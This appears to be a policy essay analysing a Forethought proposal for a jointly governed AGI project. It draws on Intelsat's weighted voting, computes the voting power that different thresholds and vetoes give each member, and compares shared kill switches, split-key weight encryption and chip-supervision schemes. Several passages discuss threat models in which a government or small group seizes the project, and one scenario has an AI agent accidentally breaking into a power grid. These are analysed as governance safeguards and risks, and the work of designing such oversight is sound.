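*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 19 countries in its annex. The United States had 61.0% of the votes and paid the same share of the estimated $200 million cost. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75% and Vatican City 0.05%.

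The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points on top of the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at the start the United States needed some European support for these decisions. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of them fell to 8.5, which those three countries could meet without the Europeans. Britain, with 8.4, fell just short of meeting it alone.

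Later members could receive no more than 17% of the votes in total, and the earlier members' shares shrank in proportion. The American share could fall from 61.0% to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), which was still a majority. Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the initial American share doesn't fit the rules, since 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9%.

### How the American share fell

European governments accepted American control because they expected it to end. Hadar writes that they lacked the bargaining power to impose their own plan in the time available, but secured a temporary agreement and conditions for its replacement.

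Intelsat's members meant to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970, but it did not take effect until 12 February 1973, and the temporary agreement continued until then. A member that benefits from temporary rules has little reason to replace them quickly, so Forethought's project could face similar delays.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), based each member's investment on its use of the satellites, and its votes on the board largely on its investment. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could therefore block such a decision only if at least three other governors joined it.

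Every state also had one vote in an assembly that normally met every two years. On general policy, though, the assembly could only give its views and make recommendations, while the board ran the satellites.

The American share kept falling as other countries used the network more. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest of any member, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. COMSAT remained a private company, but three government agencies told it how to vote, as GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996) describes.

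### What Intelsat can and can't teach an AI project

Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead may choose to share control. Congress passed its satellite law in August 1962, governments signed the treaty two years later, and the network covered every continent by 1969. Forethought adds that American AI depends on allies more than American satellites did. The Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines, could bargain harder now than it did in 1964.

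The Intelsat comparison is weaker on military use. The 1971 treaty excluded military uses from the specialised services Intelsat could offer, and armed forces built separate satellites for their secret messages. The same general AI system can plan a delivery network or an invasion, so members could not easily build a civilian system and leave military systems to each government.

Another difference from Intelsat is that the American government controlled all the rockets in 1964, while private companies own the best AI models and most of the chips today.

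The largest difference is that the leader's advantage in AGI might grow over time. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a poor deal and negotiate a better one later. Members of an AGI project that accepted 15% of the votes in the first years could find at the next negotiation that the leader no longer needed their chips, money or consent. Early decisions about AGI could therefore determine who is able to bargain later, whereas the early decisions in 1964 settled what kind of satellite to build.

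Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly, partly to undersea fibre-optic cables, which its agreements did not cover. By GAO's count, these cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, and they carried telephone calls without the echo and delay of a satellite link. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An AGI project that policed only very large training runs could lose its monopoly in a similar way. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁷-operation model with a twenty-seventh of the computing, far below the limit. Forethought's proposal would let the project change the limit, but the project would have to keep lowering it to cover ever smaller laboratories.

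### When 20% and 12% of the votes are worth the same

Suppose four members hold 52%, 20%, 16% and 12% of the votes, and a decision needs 60%. The largest member can't pass anything alone, but it can with any one partner. The other three hold only 48% together, so they can't pass anything without it.

There are seven winning coalitions: three in which the largest member has one partner, three in which it has two, and one that includes everybody. The largest member is decisive in all seven, because each would lose without it. Each other member is decisive in only one, where it is the largest member's sole partner. The member with 20% may have paid two-thirds more than the member with 12%, but both have the same voting power.

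Changing the threshold changes these numbers in ways that are hard to guess. The table shows the number of winning coalitions in which each member is decisive, and the chance that a proposal passes if all four members vote by coin toss.

| Votes needed | 52% member | 20% member | 16% member | 12% member | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
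| 60% | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 38% |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% |

Raising the voting threshold from 60% to two-thirds leaves the smallest member with no power, even though it sounds like extra protection for small members. Its 12% is no longer enough to bring the largest member up to the threshold, and any larger coalition that wins with it would also win without it. At 75%, it regains the same power as the other two.

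A veto has an even stronger effect. If the 12% member gets a veto under the 60% rule, every winning coalition must include both it and the largest member. Those two have enough votes to win by themselves, so they become equally powerful, and the members with 20% and 16% can no longer change any result.

Higher thresholds make it harder to release a dangerous model, but they also make it harder to withdraw one. A charter could therefore require fewer votes to stop a model than to release it. These counts treat every coalition as equally likely, although allies often vote together, so the counts measure what the rules permit rather than what members will do.

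### Who could stop the United States?

Forethought would divide the shares as follows.

| Holder | Share |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which would get no votes | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what the model rules may contain, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Budgets and the size of training runs are not listed as major decisions, though in 1964 Intelsat's budgets needed allied votes. A safety policy for AI development would also need two-thirds of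 the votes.

The United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds. Everyone except the United States has at most 48% combined, so the United States could veto any decision.

The allies' protection depends mainly on the rule that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. The United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. New Zealand would count as much as Japan. But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

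That omission could remove the allies' protection. The project would sell the last 23% of its shares in stages, and companies that bought some would not get votes. If two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that can be cast, then before any of those shares were sold the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. The members could prevent this by restoring the rule about founders, without taking away anything the United States had been promised in the main proposal.

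### Split weights and off-switches

A government might also ignore a vote it had lost. Forethought worries most that the United States would take over the data centres once they had produced AGI. Half of the centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

The project could encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that decrypting them would take at least six parts. This would make theft harder, but processors need decrypted weights to run a model, so soldiers who seized a data centre while the model was running might not need the other founders' parts.

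The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to a kill switch for the data centres. If each could use it alone, a country with 2% of the votes could stop the whole project. That would protect the project well against a coup, but it would also make a mistaken shutdown more likely.

Suppose that in some crisis each of nine governments has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to shut the project down, independently of the others. If any one government can order a shutdown, the chance of a wrongful one is 37%. If three must agree, it falls below 1%. Suppose instead that the danger is real and each government has a 50% chance of recognising it. The project would be stopped in 99.8% of cases if one government were enough, and in 91% if three were needed. Requiring three loses some protection but prevents most wrongful shutdowns. Governments that share intelligence would tend to make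 the same mistakes, which would narrow the difference between the two rules.

### Joint control of the computers

A rival design relies much more on the power to stop dangerous work. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites, supervise all frontier development there, and give states access to the resulting models for approved uses. States would keep their own means of halting dangerous work.

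The idea builds on *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival powers would sabotage any AI project that threatened their survival, a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The rival design would turn this threat into agreed steps. The body could first cut off a state's access to the best models, and later its computing power. If around 30% of the member states agreed, they could switch off the chips. As a last resort, a state could attack the data centres, which the body would place far from cities for that reason.

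| | Forethought's project | Joint control of computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | A coalition of democracies, with others invited later | Ideally all the leading AI states, including rivals |
| Who directs development | A board on which the United States has 52% | An international executive that member states appoint |
| Who can stop it | Four founders can block a major decision, and leaders have kill switches | A large minority of members, or one state by force |
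| Main danger | The largest member takes over | A false alarm or a military attack |

Supervising chips is practical because few companies can make the most advanced ones and inspectors can count them. Governments that distrust each other's promises about software could at least check where the chips are. The early executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority that a parliamentary assembly could dismiss.

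The body would also hold more computing power than any company does now, so capturing it would be more valuable. Its supporters answer that states could still destroy the data centres, but this is an alarming safeguard to depend on. A missile strike on one in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, possibly over misread evidence. Switches that several states control are much safer, provided that the host can't disable them first. Neither safeguard would affect weights that people have already downloaded.

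### Why would the United States agree?

Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to join. Allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee a supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, close their markets or build a rival project, as European governments built Airbus to compete with Boeing.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if spending keeps growing as it has. If the members who pay also cover the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing, the United States would pay $578 billion for one such run, and the other eight founders would pay $167 billion between them. Sharing the cost would save the United States money, but its companies already raise huge sums from private investors without giving anyone a veto.

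Those companies could resist. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offer price, and the project would forbid it to train frontier models except as a contractor or with permission. A treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The June order, which cut off allied citizens along with everyone else, suggests that the present administration does not think it must share control to get allies' help.

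Forethought concedes that many of the demands it imagines are very unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed that AGI was near and that whoever lacked it might lose all power. However, the same belief could make a president less willing to give four allies a veto over AGI.

The proposal leaves the United States in control of most decisions, which makes agreement easier but gives the allies a smaller role. The allies should probably insist on the veto over major decisions and give way on ordinary ones, because they could use the veto even if they lost every other vote.

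### One developer and nine governments

Forethought considers a monopoly one of the project's main benefits, because the members could pause for months to test a model. But the coalition would lose the protection that competing developers offer, since a small group trying to seize power would need to capture only one.

The project could also bring together a head of government and a leading AI company, an alliance that nonplus considers among the most likely routes to extreme power. The company would work under contract, half its computers would be in the United States, and the American president would direct 52% of the votes. Eight other governments would have the right to know what was happening and could block the worst decisions. This arrangement is better than the same alliance without those governments, but it may be worse than having several companies under a strong regulator.

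Governments would also have a conflict of interest. GAO found that many of Intelsat's owners also decided which satellite systems could enter their national markets, and rival companies complained that these owners kept them out. Members of an AGI project would own shares in the only frontier developer and write the safety laws that applied to it. Like the shareholders in Bostrom's plan, each would lose money by ordering a pause.

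Secrecy would make all of this harder to check. The project would need extremely tight security, because anyone who stole the weights could break its monopoly. Ministers and a few officials would see the test results, but most legislators, judges and journalists would not. Five of the founders already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and partners in such arrangements usually need permission to pass on one another's secrets. An American objection could therefore keep a Canadian parliamentary committee from seeing a report that Canadian ministers had read.

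The alliance has had this kind of problem before. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the country's arrangements for receiving material from American mass surveillance had been unlawful until December 2014, because the rules that protected people's privacy were secret. The tribunal could rule only because Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the programmes. Intelsat was immune from some lawsuits, and an AGI project with similar immunity might leave people it harmed unable to sue.

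The project could publish much of what the public needs to know without helping anyone steal its models. This includes the rules for those models, how each government voted, and every serious accident. Each member's parliament could also have its own inspector, with full access and the right to report a broken rule without the other governments' permission.

### The countries left out

The invented country of 20 million people would do about as well as it did under its contract with a private developer. Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and half by population. If 180 countries with 8 billion people qualified, this country would own about 0.04% of the project. In a year when the project paid out $500 billion, it would receive $201 million. It would have no governor on the board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment,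 which for a $1 trillion training run means over $10 billion.

Intelsat treated small investors more generously. Under the 1971 agreement, a group of at least five members from the same region could have a governor however little they had invested, with a limit of five such groups. The board Forethought proposes could copy this rule. A shared governor would have few votes, but could read the papers and object before the board made a decision.

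Taiwan would not be a founder, although its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to improve the chance that China will take part. China could buy shares later, but it would have to agree not to train its own frontier models without permission and accept an American majority on ordinary decisions.

The Soviet Union refused a similar offer. Hadar reports that it objected to Intelsat because the organization bypassed the United Nations and its weighted votes violated the equality of states. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival network, which stayed small. China is much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and its open models are only months behind. If China refused to join, the coalition would have no monopoly, and a pause would let China, its main rival, catch up.

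### What governments have set up so far

No government has proposed a project like Forethought's, and the bodies that exist have far less power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write reports that summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, including the countries that Forethought's board would leave out. Neither body deals with military AI or can block a model.

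The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

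The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement, or even that both understood it the same way.

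The incident channel may prove more useful than the broader promises. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid by accident, officials could use it to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive, though it gave neither government control over the other's weapons.
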